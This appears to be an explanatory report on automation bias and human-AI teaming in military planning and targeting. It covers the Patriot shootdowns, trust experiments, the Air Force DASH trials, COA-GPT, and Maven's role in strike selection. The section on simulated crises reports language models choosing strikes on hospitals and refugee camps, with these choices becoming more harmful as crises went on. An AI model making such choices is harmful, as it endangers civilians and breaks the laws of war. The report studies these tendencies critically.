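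Designers can introduce bias into software when they select and label data, choose an algorithm and its settings, or interpret the results. One study of ten widely used data sets found that 3.4 percent of the labels were wrong on average. Another identified at least ten subjective design choices that could affect a machine-learning system's quality, and the committee found no accepted standard for evaluating them. Users may not know about these problems. For example, software trained on one opponent's tactics will probably do badly against another's, but its output will look the same to them.

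An opponent can exploit the biases of both the software and its user. If enemy drones copy the courier's shape and route, the software may label them "harmless", which would make the sergeant less likely to look.

### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if real threats are rare. Suppose 10,000 objects fly near the airfield in a month and 100 of them are threats. The software detects 90 percent of the threats and raises a false alarm for 5 percent of the harmless objects.

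| | Flagged as a threat | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless objects | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15 percent, are real. A sergeant who has heard that the software detects 90 percent of threats may take each alarm to mean a 90 percent chance of an attack, and jam 495 harmless objects in a month. The alarm is still useful, because it raises the chance that an object is a threat from 1 percent to 15 percent. That justifies a closer look at the object, and perhaps a call to the courier company.

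After a week in which five out of six alarms were false, an operator may start to dismiss them all. The same software can therefore lead new operators to trust it too much and experienced ones to develop algorithm aversion.

The system is much more reliable when it doesn't flag an object, since only about one unflagged object in 940 is a threat. But nobody is looking for the ten threats it missed. If the sergeant spot-checked 500 unflagged objects at random, she would have only about a 40 percent chance of finding even one of them.

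### The Patriot incidents of 2003

Friendly flights far outnumbered the enemy missiles that the US Army's Patriot air-defense system engaged in Iraq in 2003. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days, or more than 4,000 flights per engagement. Because 60 Patriot units were in the field, the task force estimated that they could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft. There were three incidents, and even one serious mistake per million observations could have led to two or three.

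The task force judged eight of the nine ballistic missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, so crews had good reason to trust the system at its main job.

In the early hours of March 23, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait. A Patriot unit's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and showed it coming straight at the unit. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, received no reply and fired, killing both men on board the Tornado.

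According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The board of inquiry also found causes that had nothing to do with trust:

- The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world instead of those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado met them.
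- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that its crew didn't know about.
- The Patriot unit had not loaded the codes for another identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider air picture.
- The people who wrote the return procedures for aircraft had not taken the Patriot positions into account.

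Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame and listed the identification failure among several factors (Caplin, 2004). A crew that trusted the system less might have used its minute differently. However, it would have had little information to justify waiting, and waiting would have risked its members' lives if the missile had been real.

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy system and destroyed it with a missile, but nobody was hurt.

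On April 2, a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 on a bombing run near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, CBS News reported. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s and led a review of the incidents, explains how this happened in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before each shot, so they kept the launchers on standby while the software stayed in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a track of a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The officer directing several units ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only for them to prepare. But in automatic mode, a launcher would fire as soon as it was ready. With no ballistic missile to hit, the Patriot missile homed in on the F/A-18.

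This is a poor example of a person accepting a machine's advice, because nobody knowingly decided to fire. It shows how a commander's precaution, an officer's order and the software's settings can combine to leave nobody responsible. The standby rule was meant to increase human control, but it contributed to the accident because the officer did not know or had forgotten which mode the units were in.

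An Army board recommended a reprimand for that officer. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do. He blames the Army for naive trust in the system and for training that relied too much on rote drills. He had warned about these problems in an unpublished paper in 1992. He therefore has an interest in this explanation, but he didn't invent it after the shootdowns.

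Ding puts more weight on how the Army bought the software. Testers had found that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or included it in operators' training. The developers sought users' feedback only when the system was nearly finished and hard to change. The Defense Science Board task force recommended giving operators more control, but Ding doubts that even experienced operators could have made much difference with so little time and information. His argument fits the Tornado case well. Trust helps explain why the crew fired quickly, but with better software they would not have had to decide whether to fire.

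Organizations can also use similar technology in different ways. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis and concludes that an organization's choices about doctrine, training and certification can instill automation bias in its operators.

### An experiment in nine countries

Accidents can't show how common automation bias is, because investigators rarely study cases where someone caught the machine's mistake. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023; journal version 2024) tested about 9,000 adults in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The Russian and Chinese samples included only city residents.

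Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether each belonged to their own country or an adversary. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and could not see every feature clearly. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right. In a control condition, participants received no advice and couldn't change their answer.

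People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds in which they could, and more often in the harder rounds. They were more willing to follow an AI than a human when the adviser was still in testing, but more willing to follow a human when the adviser had been extensively tested.

Horowitz and Kahn also measured what participants knew about AI, and estimated how this affected their chance of changing an answer after AI advice.

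| Measure of AI background | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (having heard or read about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming and using AI applications) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

One explanation for over-trust in machine recommendations is the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. On this account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot can tell when to question it.

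The results fit this explanation but don't establish it. The table counts changes from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong, so a changed answer isn't necessarily an error. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, when guessing would have given them 2.5, and it is reasonable for someone who is guessing to follow a well-tested adviser. The estimate for the highest level of knowledge depends on only the 25 participants who answered both quiz questions correctly.

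One result in the appendix supports the explanation more directly. Horowitz and Kahn looked at participants who did badly during practice and counted how often they switched between right and wrong answers after AI advice. As people's AI background increased, the share of these switches that went from wrong to right rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent. At least in this group, people who knew more about AI were therefore better at choosing which advice to take.

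### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They focused on the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed its advice an estimated 8 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the survey group.

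Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing, and whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of calibrated trust. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had been told, but the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

The paper also reports that cadets and the public ignored correct advice about equally often, in 44 and 45 percent of the easier rounds. These figures are probably too high. The cadets' percentage is based on 516 rounds, which is close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9, or about 524). The advice would have been correct in only about half of those rounds, so the cadets would have ignored correct advice almost nine times in ten. That is implausible, given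 that they got 77 percent of the practice pictures right. The count seems to include rounds in which a cadet was already right and the AI agreed, so the cadet had no reason to change the answer.

It is also unclear how much of the cadets' advantage came from military training. They volunteered for the study, had higher practice scores than the public (77 percent against 52), and took the test three years after the public did, when ChatGPT had made AI familiar. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but people weren't randomly assigned to receive the training, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't prove it was the cause. Michael Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

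Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The study covers only errors of commission, because participants could correct an answer only if they received advice. Experienced officers may also behave differently from cadets.

The advice in both experiments was a bare identification and did not come from a language model, which could have argued for its answer and responded to doubts. Given the "fluency trap" that Samu and colleagues describe, a wrong answer from a language model might mislead more cadets. Researchers could test this by giving one group a wrong identification alone and another the same identification with a well-written argument.

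### Training people to question the software

The cadets' results give some reason to expect that training can reduce automation bias, but the nine-country survey suggests that a little training could make it worse. People with moderate familiarity with AI changed their answers more often than those with almost none. An hour's introduction to what AI can do might therefore make the sergeant trust it more without making her better at spotting its errors. This is a guess, because the survey compared different people and didn't train any of them.

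After 2003, the Army added situations like those in Iraq to Patriot training and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system isn't always right. But in 2017 he wrote that training was hardly any longer than before, and that crews still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events didn't follow the script.

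Crews seem to learn to spot the errors they have practiced on. Hawley therefore recommends long, hands-on training with difficult cases, so that crews learn when to trust the system. For the sergeant, this would mean weeks of practice on mixed recordings in which the software is sometimes wrong in new ways. CSET concludes that an organization's efforts against automation bias can succeed but don't rule out accidents.

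Training shouldn't make people doubt everything a machine recommends. Hawley points out that operators facing a large salvo of ballistic missiles could be overwhelmed if they don't give the software enough freedom to act.

### Confidence figures and explanations

There is weaker evidence than one might expect that displaying software's confidence helps people decide when to check it. In a 1994 experiment that the National Academies committee describes, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris displayed a system's confidence as percentages, bars, rankings or categories such as "high" and "low". The advice did not significantly improve performance, even for novices, and most formats made people slower. People decided slightly faster with the categories than when the system gave them no information. In another study, people took much longer to decide when the system gave several options similar levels of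 confidence.

Confidence figures may work better as part of a fuller display, such as the one that helped Mercado's participants reject wrong plans. A figure also has to measure what the operator needs to know. The airfield software might show "95 percent" because an object closely resembles a hostile drone, but because attacks are rare, the chance that it is one may be closer to 15 percent.

Explanations can increase reliance on wrong answers. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that misplaced trust can become more likely when explanations are simplistic or take a lot of mental effort to follow, especially among people who know little about AI. A short explanation such as "flight path matches previous attacks" sounds convincing but gives the sergeant nothing to check. She may not have time to work through a long one, and its length may make the software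 seem thorough.

The review found that the most effective designs encourage people to think critically about the output and verify it independently. The software could show the sergeant the flight plans next to the camera image and ask whether any of them match.

Designers can also show people a problem's constraints and let them find the answer. In a 2021 study by Friesen and colleagues, cited by the National Academies committee, helicopter pilots used two kinds of route-planning display. When the system proposed one route, pilots tended to follow it even if another would have saved time and fuel. When it showed the constraints and several possible routes, they more often chose the best one. This approach works better when people have time to compare options, as in flight planning, than when they have a minute to decide.

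### Judging before the advice appears

If people anchor on the software's answer, an obvious remedy is to have them commit to their own first. The National Academies committee cites research showing that the order in which people and AI share their decisions affects the quality of the result. Stein warns that reviewers who routinely see AI output before forming their own judgment gradually change how they review, and find the change hard to notice.

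Having people decide before they see a machine's advice does not fully prevent over-trust. In the aircraft experiments, every participant made an identification before seeing any advice, but members of the public still switched to the AI's answer about 18 percent of the time when it was wrong. No group saw the advice first, so the experiments can't show how many errors this order prevented. Committing to an answer may also make people defend it. Kahn and colleagues note that participants may have kept their answers because they were confident in their own judgment, not because they distrusted the AI. Deciding first could therefore reduce automation bias but increase algorithm aversion.

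It is also easy to set up badly. If the software sends the sergeant only the 585 objects it flagged, she already knows its answer, so her opinion is not independent. The software would have to mix in unflagged objects and hide all the labels until she had made her choice. With equal numbers of each and 20 seconds per object, this would take her about six and a half hours a month, which most airfields could spare. In an attack by dozens of drones at once, she would have no time for it and would have to rely on what she had learned about the software's mistakes from months of comparing its answers with her own.

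## Whether people and AI decide better together

An officer using software can make better decisions than she would alone, but still worse ones than the software would make by itself. Armed forces hope for teams that outperform both people and AI working alone. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) describes a future US Army headquarters that would do this. The National Academies committee's four conditions describe what such a team needs, but not how often teams perform this well.

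### Better than people, or better than both

A hypothetical army engineer has to judge which of 200 bridges can carry a tank. Working alone, she gets 140 right, while software gets 180 right. When she sees the software's answers and makes the final decision, she gets 168 right. The software has helped her, raising her accuracy from 70 to 84 percent, but the army would have had 90 percent correct if she had passed on the software's answers unchanged.

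Researchers use the term "human augmentation" when a person with AI does better than a person alone, and "human-AI synergy" when the pair also does better than the AI alone.

The engineer corrected 10 of the software's 20 mistakes, but she also overruled it on 22 bridges that it had judged correctly. Let a be the share of answers the software gets right, c the chance that she corrects a wrong answer, and s the chance that she spoils a right one. The pair beats the software only if

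(1 − a) · c > a · s

or, put another way, if c is more than a/(1 − a) times s. With software that is 90 percent accurate, she would have to be nine times as likely to correct a mistake as to spoil a right answer. She was about four times as likely.

An army that, for legal or ethical reasons, requires an officer to make the final decision mainly needs to know whether the software helps her. If the army also argues that her involvement makes the decisions more accurate, it needs evidence of synergy, meaning that the officer and the software together perform better than either would alone.

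### Experiments up to 2023

The best-known attempt to answer both questions is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed.

To compare scores from different tasks, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary. It includes a small correction for small samples. If engineers' scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 would mean a gain of 5 points.

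| What Vaccaro and colleagues compared | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, in tasks where people chose among fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, in tasks where people created something | +0.19 |
| The same, where people alone did better than AI alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI alone did better than people alone | −0.54 |

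On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the pair did worse than the better of the two, person or AI, did alone. This comparison is slightly biased against the pairs, because in a small experiment the higher of two scores is sometimes higher by luck. That bias probably doesn't explain effects as large as the last two in the table.

In one group of experiments, AI alone detected fake hotel reviews with 73 percent accuracy, people alone with 55 percent, and people using AI with 69 percent. On a bird identification task, AI alone scored 73 percent, people alone 81 percent, and people using AI 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

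The difference between choosing and creating matters for a headquarters because officers create courses of action and then choose one. The 2024 results suggest that officers might gain from drafting plans with AI, but that if the AI is better at choosing than they are, they might make worse choices by overruling it. The difference in results between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the average gain in creation tasks came from only 34 comparisons and may be due to chance.

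In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is the arrangement most armed forces intend to use. Explanations and confidence figures made no significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues thought that human-AI pairs might do better if the AI did only the parts of a task it was clearly better at, but only three of the experiments had assigned separate parts in advance, which was too few to test the idea.

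### Newer experiments with generative AI

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative, and all of it is now old. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with almost entirely different studies. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the figures. The agents will continue to add new papers, and the October 2026 version covers 420. An AI model from another company checked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 83 percent of the decisions about which papers to include after a full reading, and found no incorrect figures.

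The averages were similar to the earlier ones. People with generative AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is less certain, because only 54 of the 451 experiments had tested the AI alone. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outliers, the loss shrank to −0.20 but remained significant. The first figure may be too high, since smaller experiments tended to report larger gains.

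Better models alone have therefore not produced synergy. A stronger AI is harder for a human-AI pair to beat, as the example of the planner's flight schedules suggested.

Dividing the work between people and AI looks more promising than it did in 2024. Pairs that split the task showed larger gains over people alone than other pairs did, and they also did better relative to whichever partner was stronger alone. For the bridges, software might calculate loads from the drawings while the engineer inspects the damage. Gains over people alone were also larger when the AI gave explanations, which the 2024 analysis had not found. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both patterns as hypotheses to test, because they examined many features without correcting for the number of comparisons, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

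The analysis also excludes work that has not appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, so it probably lags behind the newest models. It includes little about how people's skills change over months of use, which would matter a great deal to an army.

### The US Air Force's planning sprints

The US Air Force's DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) experiments are the most extensive public trials of AI in military planning. In each two-week event, software companies and a team of military programmers build tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces in combat. The battle managers try the tools in a simulated battle at an unclassified site in Las Vegas.

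Each of the three events in 2025 covered one function:

- In DASH 1, five software teams built tools to work out what forces could and should do about something on the battlefield, such as an enemy to strike or a crew to rescue. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, gives the official results.
- In DASH 2, seven teams built tools to choose the best available weapon for each target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* is the official account, and a general's description appears in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).
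- In DASH 3, seven teams built tools to generate whole courses of action for American, Canadian and British battle managers. The official account is by Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

| Event | People alone | With AI | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Baseline | Teams decided seven times faster; tools produced three times as many valid solutions | Machine errors on par with human errors |
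| DASH 2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Accuracy on par with people; 70 percent valid in one case |
| DASH 3 | About 19 minutes to produce plans | Under 1 minute | 48 percent of people's plans workable, 97 percent of the best tool's |

In DASH 1, battle managers first worked through a scenario with their usual equipment and then through similar scenarios with the new software. Because the software always came second, some of the improvement may have come from practice. Starting half of the crews with the software would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the software.

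After DASH 2, Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that led the experiment, told reporters that not all of the AI's plans were workable. The errors were subtle. Some tools, for example, proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. Claude blamed the two-week deadline and expected later tools to do better, but he wanted a person to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

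His complaint doesn't contradict the official statement that the software was about as accurate as people, because people also make bad plans. But it does make the number of options a poor measure of success. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 percent were valid, about 90 solutions to each problem would be invalid. To find them, an officer who spent 30 seconds on each of the 300 solutions would need two and a half hours.

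DASH 3 produced the strongest result for AI. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, described the result's limits in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organizers had deliberately put the battle managers under stress and given them problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and people forgot some of what they read.

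The company behind the best tool had reworked the documents and spreadsheets so its software could use them. A headquarters in a crisis might not have anyone free to do that. Ohlund also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps toward a plan that forces can carry out.

The 97 percent figure is the best tool's score, and choosing the best tool after seeing the results overstates how good it is. If seven tools each produced workable plans 80 percent of the time and were tested on 20 plans each, there would be a 40 percent chance that at least one would score 95 percent or more by luck. Such luck can't explain the whole gap between 97 and 48 percent, but the best tool might score lower if tested again.

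Ohlund's team observed no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output. The strength of this evidence depends on how many plans they checked. If evaluators find no hallucinations in n independent plans, they can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. After 100 plans without a hallucination, the rate could still be as high as about 3 percent.

Even taken at face value, DASH 3 compares software with people, so its results can't be used to answer either question about people and AI working together. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, told Henley that some of the AI's output was "about 80% solutions" and gave her a good starting point. She may well have improved on that output. To show such an improvement, the Air Force would have to publish the share of workable plans for battle managers using the tools and for the tools alone.

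The 2026 experiments have not filled this gap. In May, the Air Force connected tools for all three functions in an event called MASH, with Space Force personnel among the operators. Because each tool built on the output of the one before, an error in the first could affect all three. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, a captain said that a task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier and that with the tool they could finish five or six in that time, though the team had also had a week's practice. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that analysis was still under way but initial trends were similar to earlier results.

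Another DASH followed in July 2026, with a crew led by a Space Force officer. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley quotes the research lead as saying that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's mental resources, but gives no figures for time, options or workable plans.

### A Swedish officer's targeting models

Peter Bovet Emanuel, a lieutenant colonel in the Swedish Armed Forces, examined two narrower tasks in a doctoral thesis, defended in May 2025, on speed, precision and efficiency in targeting. Swedish Defence University's *How AI can improve military decision support* describes the two models he built, both based on the OODA loop.

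The first model helps intelligence staff decide where to look for enemy radars. Bovet Emanuel trained a neural network on satellite images, and it learned how terrain affects radio signals. It can suggest where an opponent would probably place a radar, such as a ridge with a clear view of a valley. Staff can send a drone to the most likely places first instead of searching the whole area. The Swedish company Saab applied for a patent on the technology behind one of the models, according to Swedish Defence University's *Innovative AI research about military decision support* (2023).

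The second model uses optimization, an older kind of AI, to choose targets when resources are limited. This is hard to do by eye. For example, a commander might have six missiles and value destroying a radar at 10 points, a fuel depot at 7 and a bridge at 6. The radar would take four missiles, and the depot and bridge would take three each. If she starts with the most valuable target, she destroys the radar, scores 10 and has too few missiles left to destroy either of the others. Choosing the depot and the bridge scores 13. With three targets there are only eight combinations to compare, but with 30 there are more than a billion.

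As with the refinery and the pipeline junction, the answer depends on values that people choose, and Bovet Emanuel's model lets staff adjust it to the commander's priorities.

In the Swedish Defence University's *Remedies within warfare practices*, Bovet Emanuel set out to demonstrate how two models solve two targeting problems under specified conditions. Such a demonstration can show that software does a task well, but finding out whether officers choose better targets with it would require comparing officers with and without the models. He questions the assumption that people will always stay in control and make the final decision, so the software's performance alone may matter more to him.

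### From a commander's intent to a plan

In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) of the US Army's research laboratory used OpenAI's GPT-4 to produce courses of action from a description of the mission. They gave the model written instructions and extracts from military doctrine on subjects such as flank attacks and area defense, rather than training a new model.

The process has five steps:

1. Staff describe what the commander wants to achieve, the terrain, and every friendly and enemy unit with its type and position. They can add a map image.
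2. The model writes several courses of action, each with a name, a purpose and an order for every friendly unit.
3. Software draws the plan on a map, so that the commander doesn't have to read coordinates.
4. The commander picks one and asks for changes in ordinary language, and the model rewrites it.
5. After the commander approves a plan, software simulates it several times and reports the results.

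The first draft takes seconds, and a final plan takes a few minutes.

Goecks and Waytowich tested this in a modified version of the video game *StarCraft II*. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by bridge, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The plan gained 10 points for each friendly unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 points for each friendly unit that retreated over a bridge or was destroyed. They also counted losses on both sides separately.

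That separate count is important because a plan can score higher than another while losing far more units. Suppose one plan gets 12 units across, destroys 14 enemy units and loses five of its own, for a score of 120 + 140 − 50 = 210. Another gets all 16 across, destroys all 17 enemy units and loses 11, for a score of 160 + 170 − 110 = 220. Many commanders would prefer the first plan, which has fewer than half the losses.

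Goecks and Waytowich report that COA-GPT produced sound plans faster than either an expert or software trained by trial and error. However, the game's built-in program controlled the enemy, sending its ground forces to fixed defensive positions and its aircraft on the same patrol each time. Each friendly unit also kept to its original order until the simulation ended or someone issued a new plan. A plan that beats this opponent might fail against one that noticed where the attack was coming from and moved in response.

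To keep the comparison fair, the researchers also gave every plan the same two rounds of human feedback. In the first, they told the model to send both friendly aviation units against the enemy's aviation. In the second, they assigned the scout unit to one bridge and divided most of the other units between the two enemy artillery positions. This shows that the model can revise a plan when someone tells it how, but it doesn't test whether an officer would notice what was wrong with a plan she had never seen, which is the harder part of her job.

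GPT-4 is far behind current models, so the plans themselves would probably be better today. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes unfinished US Army work on simulation that would let commanders explore courses of action during live operations, which existing command software doesn't support well. Early experiments found practical constraints as well as benefits.

### Language models in simulated crises

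*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) examines how language models handle the risk that a tactically sound course of action could start a larger war. In the study, 214 national security experts played a crisis game in 48 teams, and three OpenAI models then simulated teams playing the same game.

The players advised the US president during a standoff near Taiwan between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats. First they set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. Then the weapon misfired and killed Chinese crew members, and the players had to respond. Across both moves, they could choose from 21 actions, from diplomacy to military strikes.

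GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, meaning that the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. With 48 teams, though, a sizable difference can go undetected. For example, if half of the expert teams chose an action and a model chose it in 60 percent of 80 games, the two would count as matching.

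The models also differed consistently from the experts. All three were more inclined to hold fire unless fired upon, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. The simulated players hardly argued, and Lamparth and colleagues describe their discussions as having a "farcical harmony". Making every player a pacifist or an "aggressive sociopath" had no significant effect on the outcome. Military staff who rehearsed a debate with such a model would miss the disagreement that makes a debate useful.

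The researchers also compared games with and without the president's three priorities: protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often when the priorities were included. It may have given most weight to the first priority, as the president had ordered, but an officer who added an instruction to avoid escalation would not expect it to fire more.

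The game has no correct answer, so a difference from the experts isn't necessarily a mistake. None of the experts played with a model's help. The results show that these models had their own tendencies, which a commander would need to know before taking their advice.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) measured one such tendency, attacking civilians. Drinkall adapted an experiment on escalation by Rivera and colleagues, in which language models ran imaginary countries. In the new version, one model controlled six countries for 14 turns and could choose three actions per country each turn from a list of 30. Five of the 30 actions were strikes on purely civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models.

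| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Average civilian strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 |

These strikes were a small share of the models' actions. Six countries each took three actions a turn for 14 turns, which makes 252 actions. Random choices would have included about 42 civilian strikes, and even LLaMA-3.1 made far fewer. But deliberately attacking a hospital that serves only civilians is a war crime however rarely it happens, and rare strikes are harder to catch. An officer reviewing LLaMA-3.1's choices would see about one civilian strike in every 73 actions, a record that encourages automation bias.

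The choices also became more harmful as the crises went on. Drinkall used past attacks to estimate the civilian casualties from each strike on a civilian or dual-use target, such as a power station. The average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, an increase that testing a model on single questions would not reveal.

Drinkall acknowledges that half of the 30 actions were strikes of some kind, which may have encouraged the models to use force, and that there was no human comparison group. The models were also general products not adapted for military use. Each model was responding to five copies of itself, so it is also hard to say how one would behave as an adviser. The causes of such escalation were just as uncertain in League and Dawson's wargame.

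The finding that transfers best from these studies is that models differ. In Drinkall's simulations, the choice of model mattered more than the region where the crisis was set. If a navy replaced one model with another in its planning software, the software's recommendations could accept more or less harm to civilians, even though no one had decided on that change.

### What a trial would need to measure

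To answer both questions about pairs, a trial would need to give the same kinds of problem to officers alone, to software alone and to officers using the software. Few of the military studies come close to this design. The published DASH 3 figures cover two of the three cases, and the crisis simulations did not include officers working with a model.

It would also need many more problems than these events have used. Suppose the software alone produces workable plans 90 percent of the time, and officers with software produce them 94 percent of the time. Evaluators would need about 720 plans from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. At DASH 2's pace of roughly 20 problems an hour, that is 36 hours of work for each group, which is possible but far longer than a demonstration.

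Someone other than the developers should choose the test problems. In MASH, programmers sat behind the operators and changed the tools in response to their comments. This is a good way to improve software, but it can also fit the software to one scenario. The Air Force and the companies both have reasons to want the tools to succeed, so a final test should use scenarios the programmers have never seen.

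Even a careful simulation leaves out much of what makes wartime decisions hard. Evaluators can judge whether an aircraft has enough fuel and the right weapon, but not how a real enemy would respond to the plan or try to deceive the software. Officers might behave differently when their own soldiers could die, and after three weeks with little sleep they might check the software's output less than they did in a two-week event in Las Vegas.

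Ohlund says future experiments will include ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These problems will be more realistic and harder to score, since two experienced colonels may disagree about which plan is better. The Air Force could have two colonels grade every plan without knowing whether a person, a program or the two together wrote it, and publish how often the colonels disagreed.

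## AI recommendations in targeting operations

Battle managers in the Las Vegas trials could reject a bad plan without harm to anyone. In the US air campaign against Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, officers used AI to help choose real targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or over 340 a day.

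### The Maven Smart System

Much of this work went through the Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts. Airwars notes that US forces first said publicly in February 2024 that the project's algorithms had helped identify targets for particular strikes, after US forces hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria.

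The present system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources into a common operating picture. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that it replaced eight or nine separate systems. From this picture, Maven produces several kinds of recommendations:

- It lists possible targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and ranks them by strategic importance.
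- It identifies the friendly unit in the best position to strike.
- It proposes a course of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions.
- After a strike, it processes damage reports and produces a new target list within minutes.

Between them, these functions cover all five of the targeting tasks that Kerbusch and colleagues picked out for AI in 2018.

A commander can select a target and the forces to attack it by clicking on one screen. In principle, officers review every target before anyone orders a strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, wrote in March that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). The statement does not specify how many officers reviewed the Iranian targets, what evidence they saw or how long they took.

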